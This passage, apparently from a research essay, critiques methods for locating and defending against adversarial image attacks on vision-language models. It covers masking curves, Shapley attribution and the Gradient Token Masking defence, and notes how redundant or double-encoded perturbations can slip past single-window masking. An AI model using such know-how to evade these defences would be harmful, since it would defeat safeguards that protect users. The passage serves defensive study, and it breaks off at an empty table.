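Zhang and colleagues report no run with clean tokens, but adding one to their existing curves would take only about four hours. Testing 20 positions in the valleys and 20 on the plateaus, with 110 prompts each, requires 4,400 replies. The plateaus matter because the attack doesn't depend on the masked tokens there. Zeros and clean tokens should therefore give nearly the same ASR, and any gap would show how much the zeros themselves disturb the attack.

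## Does a masked token correspond to a place in the picture?

A valley in the curve identifies a stretch of the token list. The attack may not be in the matching part of the picture, such as the top-left corner, because information from different parts of the picture mixes as it passes through the model. How safely we can infer the attack's location depends on where in the model the mask is applied.

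### Masks over pixels

A mask corresponds most clearly to a place in the picture when it covers pixels and the attacker changes one small square. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence for image classifiers designed for this case. In its main example, the attacker can change any 5 by 5 square of pixels in a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten digit. The defence slides a 7 by 7 mask over the image, one pixel at a time. The mask fits in 28 − 7 + 1 = 22 positions in each direction, so the classifier produces a 22 by 22 grid of predictions.

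If the attacker's square starts in row a, the mask hides all of its rows when the mask starts in row a−2, a−1 or a. The same holds for the columns, so a 3 by 3 cluster of grid cells comes from images in which the mask hides the whole square. The cluster's size follows from applying the valley formula w − s + 1, for an attack that fails only when the mask covers all of it, to both rows and columns.

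In those nine cells, the classifier receives what it would have received from the clean image under the same mask, so nothing the attacker draws in the square can change the answers there. The defence therefore lets each 3 by 3 block of cells vote for a class if all nine cells agree. If every block of a clean image votes for "7", at least one block must still vote for "7" after an attack. If the attacker gets another block to vote for "1", the conflict sets off an alarm. Otherwise, the answer stays "7". On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one setting of a slightly softer voting rule classified 90.6% of clean images correctly and guaranteed 62.1% against any 5 by 5 square.

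The count of nine assumes that the square is at least two pixels from the edge. If the mask has to stay inside the image, as a 22 by 22 grid implies, only one position hides a square in the very corner, so the guarantee doesn't follow there. Letting the mask overhang the edge by two pixels would fix this.

McCoyd and colleagues also had to train the classifier on masked images. Without that training the defence was "extremely ineffective", presumably because the masks themselves changed the answers.

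None of this works for a perturbation that covers the whole image, as in two of the three published token curves. The mask hides 49 of the 784 pixels, so the attacker still controls the other 735 in each of the 484 masked images. Some mask positions may still weaken the attack more than others, but a cluster of changed answers no longer shows where the perturbation is.

### Masks over the features of a convolutional network

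Pixel masks are slow because the whole network has to run again for each one. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, report that the McCoyd defence takes about 1,446 seconds for a single image of ordinary size. Running most of the network once and sliding the mask over its internal features is much faster. But a feature mask can hide the attack only if the attacker's square has affected a small, known group of features.

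Whether it has depends on the receptive field, the set of pixels that can influence a given feature. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, worked out how wide a feature mask has to be. Suppose the attacker's square is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighbouring receptive fields are s pixels apart. A receptive field overlaps the square in p + r − 1 of its possible positions, and only one position in every s has a feature, so the mask needs a width of

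$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features. Take a 32-pixel square, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image. In BagNet-17, a network designed to have small receptive fields, r is 17 and s is 8. The mask has to be 6 features wide, which is 36 of the 676 features in the map. In the standard ResNet-50, r is 483 and s is 32. The formula gives a width of 17, but the whole map is only 7 by 7, so no mask can hide the square and leave anything to classify.

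The formula gives a worst case, because a feature depends far more on the centre of its receptive field than on the edges, as Xiang and colleagues point out. They measured the actual spread by classifying each ResNet-50 feature separately. On a set of photographs from ten classes, a square covering 3% of the pixels raised the share of features classified incorrectly from 15.3% to 56.4%. The square therefore affected far more than 3% of the feature map, but not all of it.

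Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *PatchGuard++*, combined the two ideas by sliding a mask over the feature map of a network with 33-pixel receptive fields. They raised an alarm whenever a confident answer with the mask differed from the answer without it. On CIFAR-10 this did about as well as the pixel masks of McCoyd and colleagues at comparable settings and used about a hundredth of the computation (78.0% of clean images correct and 76.3% guaranteed, against 78.8% and 77.6% for the pixel masks). When receptive fields are small, masking features can therefore locate an attack almost as reliably as masking pixels.

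The first layers of ordinary convolutional networks also preserve location, because each feature there depends on only a few pixels. Han and colleagues took the 200 strongest first-layer activations in each of 12,000 images. These activations formed a single cluster in about 86% of the attacked images, but more than three clusters in about 80% of the clean ones. Covering the cluster raised the detection rate for attacked objects from 17.9% to 72.8%, and the rate for clean objects was still 97.4%.

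### What an image token contains

A vision transformer has no small receptive fields. Because of self-attention, a square in one corner of the image can in principle change every token, so the PatchGuard argument gives no guarantee for any mask that covers only some of the tokens.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, trained simple classifiers to name the main object in a photograph from a single output vector of the encoder DINOv2. Using the vector for a patch in the middle of the picture, a classifier chose correctly among 1,000 classes 73.3% of the time, compared with 85.6% for the vector that DINOv2 uses to summarise the whole image. A patch of 14 by 14 pixels rarely shows enough to identify the object, so much of the information in its vector must have come from the surroundings.

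Some tokens lose almost all the local content of their patches. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) describes tokens in large vision transformers whose vectors are far longer than the rest. These high-norm tokens tend to appear in plain areas such as sky or a blank wall. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) summarises tests showing that they are poor inputs for predicting a patch's position or reconstructing its pixels, but good inputs for classifying the whole image. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, classification using these tokens scored 84.5%, almost as high as with the summary vector. The usual interpretation is that the network stores information about the whole image in tokens whose local content it doesn't need.

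The number of such tokens depends on the cut-off. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the longest 2% of tokens, which would be about 12 of the 576 in a LLaVA-1.5 picture. The usual remedy is to train the encoder with register tokens, but *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) notes that these may not be enough in larger models.

Jiang and colleagues also showed that these tokens are only loosely tied to the picture. In one CLIP-type encoder, fewer than ten neurons in the sixth layer seemed to cause the high norms. By copying the activations of such neurons to other slots, they could place high-norm tokens wherever they wanted, even in the shape of a heart. If an attack relied on a high-norm token, the valley in a masking curve might point to a patch of sky while the pixels responsible were somewhere else.

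Such tokens could matter to an attack because the language model attends to them. In LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, which has a CLIP encoder, Jiang and colleagues found that they drew strong attention from the position where the model produces its answer. Tokens that attract attention out of proportion to their content are called attention sinks. Ordinary tasks don't seem to depend on them. When Jiang and colleagues moved the high-norm activity into an extra slot and withheld that slot from the language model, the average score on eight tests stayed at 46.2. An attack may still exploit these tokens, since its optimiser keeps any change that makes the target text more likely.

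The same procedure would be a useful check on a masking curve. If an attack still worked after the high-norm activity had moved to the withheld slot, the high-norm tokens couldn't have been carrying it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the procedure also changes the other tokens slightly, which might be enough to break a fragile attack. It would be simpler to plot each token's norm beneath the curve and see whether the valleys coincide with the highest norms. This adds no work beyond a comparison with the clean picture, which is needed because an attack could itself raise a token's norm.

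One experiment supports the idea that tokens still correspond to places in the picture at least partway through an encoder. About 1,000 photographs had a misleading word written over the object, which made CLIP choose the wrong label 50.5% of the time. Jiang and colleagues found the word with text-recognition software and masked it in two ways. Replacing its pixels with their average colour lowered this rate to 7.6%, and moving high-norm activity onto the matching token positions inside the encoder lowered it to 7.5%. Since the two masks worked about equally well, most of the word's influence was still at its own token positions at that stage. However, the sliding-window mask is applied after the encoder's last layer, when the tokens have had more opportunity to mix, and a written word is not an optimised perturbation.

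### Rows and squares

Even if every token described only its own patch, a window of consecutive tokens would cover an awkward shape in the picture. LLaVA-1.5 orders its tokens row by row, 24 to a row, so a window of 8 usually covers a strip 112 pixels wide and 14 pixels high. A window that starts at any of the last 7 positions in a row continues at the left edge of the next row.

If an attack occupies a block of 4 by 4 tokens, its 16 tokens form four separate runs of four on the list, each starting 24 places after the previous one. The span from the first token to the last is 3 × 24 + 4 = 76 tokens, so a window must be at least that long to cover the block. The shortest such window also masks 60 tokens outside the block.

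| Window width | Most tokens of the block it can cover | Share of the picture it masks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 24 | 4 | 4.2% |
| 28 | 8 | 4.9% |
| 52 | 12 | 9.0% |
| 76 | 16 | 13.2% |

The curve's shape depends on how many of the 16 tokens the attack can lose and still work. If losing any one of them makes it fail, a window of 8 produces four valleys, each 11 positions wide and each starting 24 positions after the last. A reader who read the horizontal axis as a map of the image would see four separate weak points instead of one square. At window widths of 21 or more, the valleys merge, and the formula for a single run would then give 76 adjacent critical tokens.

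If the attack fails only when it loses five of its 16 tokens, no window narrower than 25 tokens has any effect. The curve would be flat at widths of 8, 16 and 24, although the attack occupies less than 3% of the picture. A plateau at narrow widths can therefore occur even when the attack is confined to a small area.

Sliding a square mask over the grid of tokens avoids both problems. On LLaVA-1.5, a 4 by 4 mask has 21 × 21 = 441 positions, fewer than the 576 of the ordinary test, and one of those 441 covers the block exactly. A researcher can also cut an existing curve into rows of 24 and stack them, so that valleys from a square attack line up in a column.

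Zhang and colleagues' curve for a square 100 pixels wide is the only published one that could be tested in this way. Qwen2-VL combines patches so that each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so the square touches four or five tokens in each of four or five rows. If the attack's effect stayed in those tokens, narrow windows should produce at most five valleys, spaced one row apart. The paper mentions several "narrow intervals", which would fit this pattern but would also fit critical tokens scattered over the picture. Telling the two apart requires the start index of each valley, the position of the square and the size of the image, none of which the paper's text gives. Another attack in the paper uses a square 400 pixels wide, so if all the images were the same size, each row had at least 14 tokens.

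### Pictures that the model encodes twice

Some models split a large picture into crops and also encode a thumbnail of the whole, so they encode each part of the picture twice. LLaVA-NeXT's 2,880 tokens are one thumbnail and four crops of 576 tokens each. InternVL adds a thumbnail whenever it splits a picture, and Phi-3-Vision, one of the three models on which Zhang and colleagues tested GTM, combines a global view with crops. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL encode each picture only once, so double encoding doesn't affect the published curves.

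In a model with a thumbnail, each part of the picture has two sets of tokens, one from the crops and one from the thumbnail, often hundreds of positions apart in the sequence. A narrow window can mask only one set at a time. If either set is enough for the attack to work, the curve stays flat at every window position, even when the attack is confined to one small square. The thumbnail tokens may contribute less to the attack, because shrinking the picture can destroy a faint perturbation, but the attacker optimises over both views and can adapt the perturbation to either. To mask a place in the picture, the researcher has to work out which pixels each token covers and zero every token that overlaps the chosen area, in both the crops and the thumbnail.

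### Checking the masks against a known square

Comparing pixel masks with token masks on the same attack would show how closely a token corresponds to a place in the picture, provided that the attack changes only a square in a known position. On LLaVA-1.5, a square of 98 by 98 pixels aligned with the patch grid covers 7 by 7 = 49 image patches, or 8.5% of the picture. Let R be the set of 49 tokens that match these patches.

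The first measurement doesn't need the language model. Outside the square, the clean and the attacked picture are identical, so any difference between their tokens outside R must have spread through the encoder's self-attention. The share of the total change that stayed in place is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \|e_i^{\text{adv}} - e_i^{\text{clean}}\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{576} \|e_i^{\text{adv}} - e_i^{\text{clean}}\|^2}$$

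A λ near 1 means that almost all of the change is where the square is. If the change were spread evenly over the picture, λ would be 0.085. Computing λ takes only two runs of the encoder.

A large change in a token may still have little effect on the answer, so the next step is to measure ASR. Restoring the clean pixels in the square removes the attack by definition, so a more informative test leaves the pixels alone and puts clean tokens into the 49 slots of R. If ASR falls to zero, masking those tokens has the same effect on ASR as masking the square. If it stays high, the encoder has copied enough of the attack into other tokens for the attack to work without R. A keep-only test on the same 49 tokens would show whether they are sufficient. With 110 prompts, these two tests and an unmasked run take 330 replies, or about 18 minutes at Zhang and colleagues' speed. Testing ten blocks of the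 same size elsewhere in the picture would add an hour and show whether the position of the mask matters.

ASR could reach zero while part of the attack still influenced the output. Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, developed a finer measure for visible or audible commands hidden in images, sound and video. They blanked the region that contained the command and compared the model's probabilities for the next text token with and without it:

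$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, S) + \mathrm{KL}(S \,\|\, Q)\big]$$

Q is the distribution with the command present, S is the distribution with it blanked, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For audio commands to a small model, a defence called ARGUS cut the rate of successful attacks from 8.5% to 0.1%, but D fell only from 6.26 to 5.15. The model's output still depended heavily on the attacks, even though they almost never succeeded. For the location test, Q would come from the picture with clean tokens in R, and S from the picture with clean pixels in the square. A value of D near zero would mean that no effective trace of the attack remained outside R.

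Repeating the test with the square in different places would show whether the critical tokens correspond to a place in the picture. If the tokens follow the square, they represent a place. If they stay in the same patch of sky, the attack probably works through tokens that the model uses for storage. Collecting the model's replies would take little computing time, but optimising the attacks would take much more. Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours on one graphics card for each image, so testing ten positions could take five days.

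An attack that changes every pixel has no known square to check against, but a weaker check is possible. The researcher can restore the clean pixels in one block of patches at a time, then restore the matching tokens instead, and compare the two maps of ASR. If ASR is lowest in the same places on both maps, the tokens and the pixels behind them matter in the same places. If restoring a block's tokens lowers ASR sharply but restoring its pixels does not change it, the tokens' contribution to the attack comes from pixels elsewhere in the picture.

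## What masking one window at a time cannot see

An attack can depend entirely on two regions of an image and still produce a flat masking curve. A sliding window covers one place at a time, so it never masks both regions together.

### One region, with everything else in place

Divide the image tokens into d regions and call the full set N. Let v(S) be the ASR when the regions in S keep their adversarial tokens and all the others hold a replacement value. In this notation, the occlusion score of a region R is

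$$\mathrm{occ}(R) = v(N) - v(N \setminus R)$$

On a masking curve, R is the window and occ(R) is the depth of the drop at that position. The score measures what R contributes when everything else is present, not what it would contribute if other regions were missing too. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) expresses the same limit in its notation, which gives occlusion a term for each single feature and sets the term for every larger group to zero.

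Sarpong and Commey call occlusion a "single-coalition Shapley estimate". The Shapley value, which dates from 1953, is a rule for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, and a coalition is any group of them. For region i it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in S come before i in a random order. A researcher could start with every region of the image replaced and restore the adversarial regions one by one in random order. The Shapley value of region i is the average rise in ASR when the researcher restores i. Occlusion covers only the orders in which i is restored last, which make up 1/72 of all orders when there are 72 regions.

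Shapley values always add up to the total effect, v(N) − v(∅), where v(∅) is the ASR with every region replaced. Occlusion scores can add up to more or less than that.

### Backups and joint requirements

Take two distant regions, A and B, and suppose that nothing else in the image matters. The Shapley value of A is then

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A,B) - v(B)\big]$$

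and the last bracket is A's occlusion score. The table compares an attack that works from either region with one that needs both.

| | Either region suffices | The attack needs both |
|---|---|---|
| ASR with only A replaced | 1 | 0 |
| ASR with only B replaced | 1 | 0 |
| ASR with both replaced | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion score of each region | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the occlusion scores | 0 | 2 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |
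| Shapley value of each region | ½ | ½ |

If either region A or region B is enough for the attack to work, masking one leaves the other in place, and the curve is flat. If the attack needs both, masking either one stops it, so the curve has two valleys of full depth, and adding them counts the attack twice. The Shapley values add up to the attack's total effect in both cases, but they are also identical in both cases, so a researcher can't use them to determine whether the attack needs only one region or both.

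*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) states an assumption that makes an occlusion map easy to read, which is that a single region is both sufficient (keeping only that region leaves the score unchanged) and necessary (masking it makes the score collapse). Neither attack in the table satisfies this assumption.

An attack that combines redundant regions with jointly necessary ones is harder to spot. Suppose it needs region C and also needs either A or B. The occlusion scores are 1 for C and 0 for A and B. They add up to the total effect, and the curve has one clean valley, so neither check reveals a problem. But C can't sustain the attack alone, and the Shapley values reflect this by assigning 2/3 to C and 1/6 each to A and B.

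Backups of this kind are common in ordinary pictures. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, deleted pixels from 50,000 photographs, most important first, and tracked a classifier's confidence in the correct label. The area under the confidence curve was 0.096 for photographs with one object of the labelled class and 0.132 for those with five or more, so confidence lasted longer when there were several objects. Sakowicz compares the extra objects to redundant infrastructure, but redundancy can't be the whole explanation. Confidence also returned more slowly for photographs with several objects when the pixels were added to a blurred picture, although restoring one object out of five should have been enough to bring it back.

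The same problem occurs with text. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports tests on prompts with duplicated or overlapping passages. Scores based on removing parts of the prompt concentrated on the user's question, since the model can't do the task without it. The paper describes this as confusing whether a part of the prompt can be removed with how much information it contributes.

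### Interactions and the edges of a valley

*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) shows how occlusion divides up joint effects. The paper writes the model's output as a Taylor series, a sum of terms built from powers and products of the inputs' distances from a baseline. A term with only one input is that input's independent effect, while a term that multiplies several inputs is an interaction, which is zero when any of them is at its baseline. The paper proves that fourteen attribution methods, including occlusion and the Shapley value, compute weighted sums of these effects and differ only in the weights.

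Their example is a classifier that scores how much a scene looks like a study room:

$$f = 3\,x_{\text{book}} + 2\,x_{\text{desk}}\,x_{\text{lamp}}\,x_{\text{book}}$$

where each x is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it isn't. With all three objects present, f is 5. Removing the book costs 5 points, and removing the desk or the lamp costs 2, so the occlusion scores add up to 9. Occlusion has counted the three-way interaction once for each member. The Shapley value divides it equally, which gives 3⅔ for the book and ⅔ each for the desk and the lamp.

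A success rate built from yes-or-no outcomes has no useful Taylor series. But Deng and colleagues also proved that the total interaction within a group equals a quantity from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend, which requires only the outputs with different parts masked. For two regions it is

$$J(A,B) = v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\varnothing)$$

This is −1 if either region alone is enough for the attack and +1 if both are necessary, so its sign distinguishes the two cases, which have the same Shapley values.

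Masking a whole patch adds another error. Every pixel i in the patch P receives the same score:

$$a_i = \sum_{k \in P} \psi(k) + \sum_{|S|>1,\; S \cap P \neq \varnothing} J(S)$$

Here ψ(k) is the independent effect of pixel k, and the second sum includes every interacting group S that overlaps the patch, even if S doesn't contain pixel i. The same holds for image tokens. If tokens 203 and 400 interact, masking tokens 200 to 207 together attributes that interaction to all eight, although only token 203 is involved.

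The edges of a valley can therefore extend beyond the critical tokens. If token 200 is the only critical token and the window is 8 tokens wide, the failing windows together cover tokens 193 to 207. Colouring in all 15 would mark 14 irrelevant tokens.

Comparing neighbouring windows is more precise. Moving the window's start from 192 to 193 restores token 192 and masks token 200, so the fall at the left edge points to token 200. Moving the start from 200 to 201 restores token 200, so the right edge also points to token 200.

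Even then, a token at the edge may matter only in combination with others in the window. Suppose tokens 200 and 205 are backups for each other, so masking either one alone does nothing. Only the windows that start at 198, 199 and 200 cover both, which makes the valley three positions wide. Its left edge points to token 205 and its right edge to token 200. The earlier width formula, for a run that must disappear completely, would give six adjacent tokens when only two are involved.

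### Masking two windows at once

The direct way to find a pair of backups is to mask every pair of windows. The table shows how long this would take for LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens, assuming 110 prompts per mask and the 3.28 seconds per reply that Zhang and colleagues measured.

| Test | Masks | Replies | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each block of eight tokens | 72 | 7,920 | 7 hours |
| Every pair of blocks | 2,556 | 281,160 | 11 days |
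| Every group of three blocks | 59,640 | 6,560,400 | 249 days |
| Every pair of single tokens | 165,600 | 18,216,000 | 1.9 years |

Scanning pairs of blocks is practical, especially for a first pass with 20 prompts, which takes about two days, but scanning pairs of single tokens takes too long. A pair scan also misses an attack with three backups, because one always remains unmasked.

Fixed blocks can cut an important region in two. Sakowicz calls this "feature slicing" and demonstrates it on a photograph of several goldfish. Drawing a boundary through the highest-scoring fish lowered its score and made another fish look most important. In a pair scan, a backup that straddles two blocks may still work when one of them is masked, so the researcher should repeat the scan with the blocks shifted by four tokens.

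Masking two windows together can break an attack even when the windows are not backups for each other. In the made-up image from earlier sections, the attack can lose 10 of its 100 units of push and still work. Masking a block of eight strong tokens removes about 8 units, so the attack survives. Masking two such blocks leaves about 83 units, so the attack fails. The pair scan would give the same result for two backups, but neither of these blocks could come close to sustaining the attack alone.

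Keeping one block and replacing everything else would tell these cases apart. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) uses a rule of this type for vision-language models with two inputs. It credits each input that, when given alone, leads the model to the same answer as both inputs together. Both inputs get credit if either is enough, and neither does if the answer needs both.

For an attack, the researcher would keep one block of adversarial tokens in an otherwise clean image. Testing all 72 blocks this way takes another seven hours. It finds backups that single masks miss, but it misses attacks that need two distant blocks, because keeping either one alone gives an ASR of zero. Together, the two scans cover both simple cases in about 14 hours. The keep-one scan would probably still miss an attack spread over many blocks, and the researcher would have to keep larger sets.

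### Masking the first valley and scanning again

Another option is to leave the first valley masked and run the window over the rest of the image. Sakowicz describes a variant of GLAS, a method for image classifiers, that does this by gradually excluding the most important areas. Secondary areas then become visible, which helps when one object dominates the map.

Repeated masking transfers poorly to attacks. A classifier may still recognise a second dog after the first is masked, but if masking a valley brings ASR to zero, a second scan has no attack left to measure. Repeated masking is useful when the first mask lowers ASR only partly, for example from 100% to 50%, because a second scan can then show what the remaining successes depend on. With blocks of eight, each further round takes at most seven hours.

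A flat curve has no valley to start from, but the researcher could mask a random half of the blocks and, if the attack still works, scan the other half. With two backups, there is about a 51% chance that exactly one of them is in the masked half, and the other then appears as an ordinary valley. A fragile attack would fail with half the image masked, so the researcher would have to mask smaller shares and try more of them.

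### Random subsets

Exact Shapley values require an output for every possible subset of regions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 regions, and 72 blocks have 2⁷² subsets. The researcher can instead restore the blocks in a few random orders and average the results. Ten orders take 79,200 replies, or three days, and the variance of the estimate is inversely proportional to the number of orders.

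RISE, a method for image classifiers, masks random subsets without following an order. With M masks that each leave a region visible with probability p, the score of region i is

$$\mathrm{RISE}_i = \frac{1}{Mp}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v(S_m)\,z_i^{(m)}$$

where S_m is the set of visible regions under mask m, and z is 1 if region i is among them and 0 if not. This estimates the average output when region i is visible. According to Sakowicz, about 300 masks are usually enough for a coarse grid, while a fine one can need thousands or tens of thousands. With 110 prompts per mask, 300 masks take 30 hours and 10,000 take six weeks. Using one randomly chosen prompt per mask would cut the second figure to about nine hours, at the price of a noisier estimate.

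The scores also contain an error that Sakowicz calls "saliency misattribution". When an important region and an irrelevant one are visible together, both are credited with the output. Suppose again that either A or B suffices. With p = 0.5, A scores 1, but an irrelevant region scores 0.75, because A or B is visible in three-quarters of the masks. With p = 0.9, the irrelevant region scores 0.99. Sakowicz also found, in a photograph of a dog and a cat, that the gap between important and irrelevant regions narrowed as the share of visible cells rose.

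Subtracting the average output when region i is masked removes this shared credit. With p = 0.5, A and B then score ½ and irrelevant regions score zero on average, though regions that co-occur by chance still add noise.

It is hard to choose a good p for attacks. Masking half of the tokens may break nearly every attack, which would leave nothing to compare. Masking only 5% leaves more attacks working, but a mask then covers both of two backups only once in 400 tries. Only about 25 of 10,000 masks would show what happens when both are hidden.

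### What valleys and plateaus allow one to infer

A deep valley is good evidence that the attack depends on something in the masked window, provided that the replacement value is sound. The attack fails when that window is masked and the rest of the image is intact, and interactions elsewhere in the image cannot change this.

A plateau shows only that the attack still works when any one of its windows is masked. Zhang and colleagues infer from their plateaus that many tokens are "redundant for preserving the adversarial effect". That is fair for one window at a time, but the attack might not survive losing all of those tokens together. If two regions are backups for each other, each is redundant in this sense, but the attack still needs one of them.

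The same gap affects their explanation of why GTM does only moderate harm on questions about tiny objects. They suggest that the model can spread information about such an object over several tokens, whereas attacks depend on a more concentrated set. Their evidence that attacks are concentrated comes from the masking analysis, but that analysis would show the same plateaus if parts of an attack were also duplicated in other tokens.

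The published attacks probably don't have complete backups, since they usually fail when GTM zeroes 5% of the tokens. The mixed case is still possible, with one indispensable region and two interchangeable ones hidden in the plateau. A keep-only test would reveal it, because ASR would fall when clean tokens replaced the whole plateau at once. The test takes 110 replies, or six minutes.

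## Do gradient scores find the same tokens, even against an attacker who expects them?

A defender who receives a suspicious picture can't run the window test, because counting successes requires knowing the attacker's goal, and the defender doesn't even know whether there is an attack. The test is also slow. Even with only the user's own prompt, 576 windows at 3.28 seconds per reply take about half an hour. Evaluating scoring methods is slow for the same reason, since changing one token at a time takes a separate pass through the model for every token. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) therefore changes ranked tokens in at most 20 groups.

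Gradient Token Masking (GTM) avoids the search. The model processes the picture and the prompt once, up to the point where it would choose the first token of its reply. A single backward pass then computes a gradient for every image token. The gradient measures how much a chosen output would change if each input number changed slightly. GTM sets the 5% of image tokens with the largest gradients to zero before the model writes its reply. Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 3.50 seconds per reply with GTM, against 3.28 seconds with no defence.

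### Two outputs to differentiate

Ideally, the defender would take the gradient of the log-probability of the attacker's whole target text:

$$\big\| \nabla_{e_j} \log P(t_{1:l} \mid x, y) \big\|_2$$

A large value means that a small change to image token j could make the target much more or less likely. The defender doesn't know the target, but could use the model's own reply instead. The model would then have to write one reply for scoring and another after masking, which would roughly double the response time.

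*Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes Token Highlighter, an earlier defence for text prompts. The defence assumes that a jailbreak makes the model begin its reply with a phrase such as "Sure, here's", scores each prompt token by its gradient for that phrase, and shrinks the vectors of the top-scoring tokens. This assumption is reasonable for jailbreaks but useless against an image that makes the model refuse a harmless question.

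A cheaper option is to use only the first token of the reply, which the model has already computed. Call it τ and its probability π(τ). The model gets this probability from logits, the raw scores z that it gives to all possible next tokens. The gradient is

$$\nabla_{e_j} \log \pi(\tau) = \big(1-\pi(\tau)\big)\Big[\nabla_{e_j} z_\tau - \sum_{k \ne \tau} \frac{\pi(k)}{1-\pi(\tau)} \nabla_{e_j} z_k\Big]$$

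The bracket compares the effect of image token j on the logit of τ with its average effect on the logits of the alternatives.

Gradient scores for the first word of the reply work badly when the attacker's target starts with the word the model would have written anyway. Suppose the model would normally answer "I see a dog" and the attacker's target is "I cannot answer that". The two replies differ only from the second word on. The gradient for "I" shows which image tokens make "I" more likely than other first words, and ordinary parts of the picture may do that as much as the attack does.

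Zhang and colleagues call this token alignment. They prove that, under alignment, the gradient on the adversarial image equals the gradient on the clean image, apart from an error proportional to the change in the image tokens. They also point out that the gradient approaches zero as the model becomes certain of its first word. This doesn't change the order of the image tokens, because the factor 1−π(τ) is the same for all of them.

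GTM uses a different output. Let h₁ be the hidden state at the last layer from which the model predicts the first token. The score of image token j is

$$s_j = \big\| \nabla_{e_j} \|\mathbf{h}_1\|_2 \big\|_2$$

This is the fastest rate at which a small change to token j can change the length of h₁. The score doesn't refer to any word, so the defender doesn't have to guess the target.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, studied the same formula in text models, and their interpretation helps explain what GTM measures. The logits are a fixed matrix W times the hidden state, so

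$$z = W\mathbf{h}_1 = \|\mathbf{h}_1\| \, W\hat{\mathbf{h}}_1$$

where ĥ₁ is the direction of h₁. If the direction stays the same, a longer vector widens the gaps between logits. A gap of 2 gives the top word odds of about 7 to 1 over its rival. Making the vector half as long again widens the gap to 3 and raises the odds to 20 to 1. So the score ranks image tokens by how much they affect the model's confidence, whatever the model is about to write.

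This interpretation applies to the hidden state after the model's final rescaling step. Changing the state's length before that step wouldn't affect the logits, because the rescaling would cancel the change. Zhang and colleagues don't specify in their definition which of the two states they use.

Ordinary content can also have a high GTM score. *Entropy-Gradient Grounding* uses a closely related method, the gradient of the model's uncertainty about its next word, to find the parts of an unaltered picture that a question depends on. A high score therefore doesn't mean a token is adversarial. GTM should stop an attack that has become one of the main influences on the model's next word, but on a clean picture it will tend to remove useful evidence.

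### What the ranking theorem assumes

In support of GTM, Zhang and colleagues also prove that ranking image tokens by s_j gives the same order as ranking them by the gradient for the attacker's whole target, up to a small error.

The proof splits the loss (the negative log-probability of the target) into a part for the first token and a part for the later ones. Under token alignment, the first part contains almost no information about the attack, so the proof treats it as background. For the later tokens, it assumes that their probabilities depend on the picture mainly through h₁. Let J_j be the matrix that describes how h₁ responds to small changes in image token j, and let g be the direction in h₁ along which the loss for the later tokens changes fastest. Leaving out the background,

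$$\nabla_{e_j} \mathcal{L} \approx J_j^{\top} \mathbf{g}, \qquad s_j = \frac{\| J_j^{\top} \mathbf{h}_1 \|_2}{\|\mathbf{h}_1\|_2}$$

The two expressions differ mainly in the vector that J_j multiplies. The proof then assumes that the vectors line up:

$$\mathbf{g} \approx \lambda \mathbf{h}_1, \quad \lambda > 0$$

With this assumption, the size of the loss gradient is s_j times λ‖h₁‖. That second factor is the same for every image token, so the rankings match.

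Nearly all of the conclusion depends on this assumption. For example, suppose a small change to token A moves h₁ by 3 units along its own direction and 1 unit sideways, while the same change to token B moves it 1 unit along and 3 units sideways. GTM ranks A first, which is correct if g points along h₁. But if g points sideways, B affects the target three times as much as A. GTM's order is wrong here once the angle between g and h₁ exceeds 45 degrees.

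There is no general reason to expect a small angle. The hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are typically about 89 degrees apart. Training could bring g and h₁ much closer, but Zhang and colleagues do not report measuring the angle.

The step before it is also doubtful. In a standard transformer, the model uses the last layer's output at a position only to choose the next token. When it generates later tokens, it gets information about the image and the earlier text from the vectors that enter each layer, and h₁ isn't one of them. Once the first token is fixed, changing h₁ alone wouldn't affect the later tokens. At best, h₁ summarises the information that they get by other routes. It may be a good summary, but the proof assumes this too.

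The theorem against the probability score also creates a problem for GTM. The theorem assumes that the attack changes the image tokens only slightly and that the model responds smoothly. If h₁ also responds smoothly, the same argument shows that GTM's scores on the adversarial image are close to its scores on the clean image. GTM would then mask mostly the same tokens with or without an attack. If the attack changes the image tokens too much for this argument to hold, the case against the probability score also weakens.

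A researcher who knows the target text can check all this without measuring g. They can compute the full-target gradient for every image token and compare that ranking with GTM's. They can also score the clean image to see how many of the top 29 tokens change when the attack is present. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison, so their evidence for the score is how well the defence works.

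### The two scores in practice

Zhang and colleagues compared GTM's hidden-state score with the first-token probability score, using the same masking procedure for both.

| Attack | ASR with no defence | ASR with probability score | ASR with hidden-state score |
|---|---|---|---|
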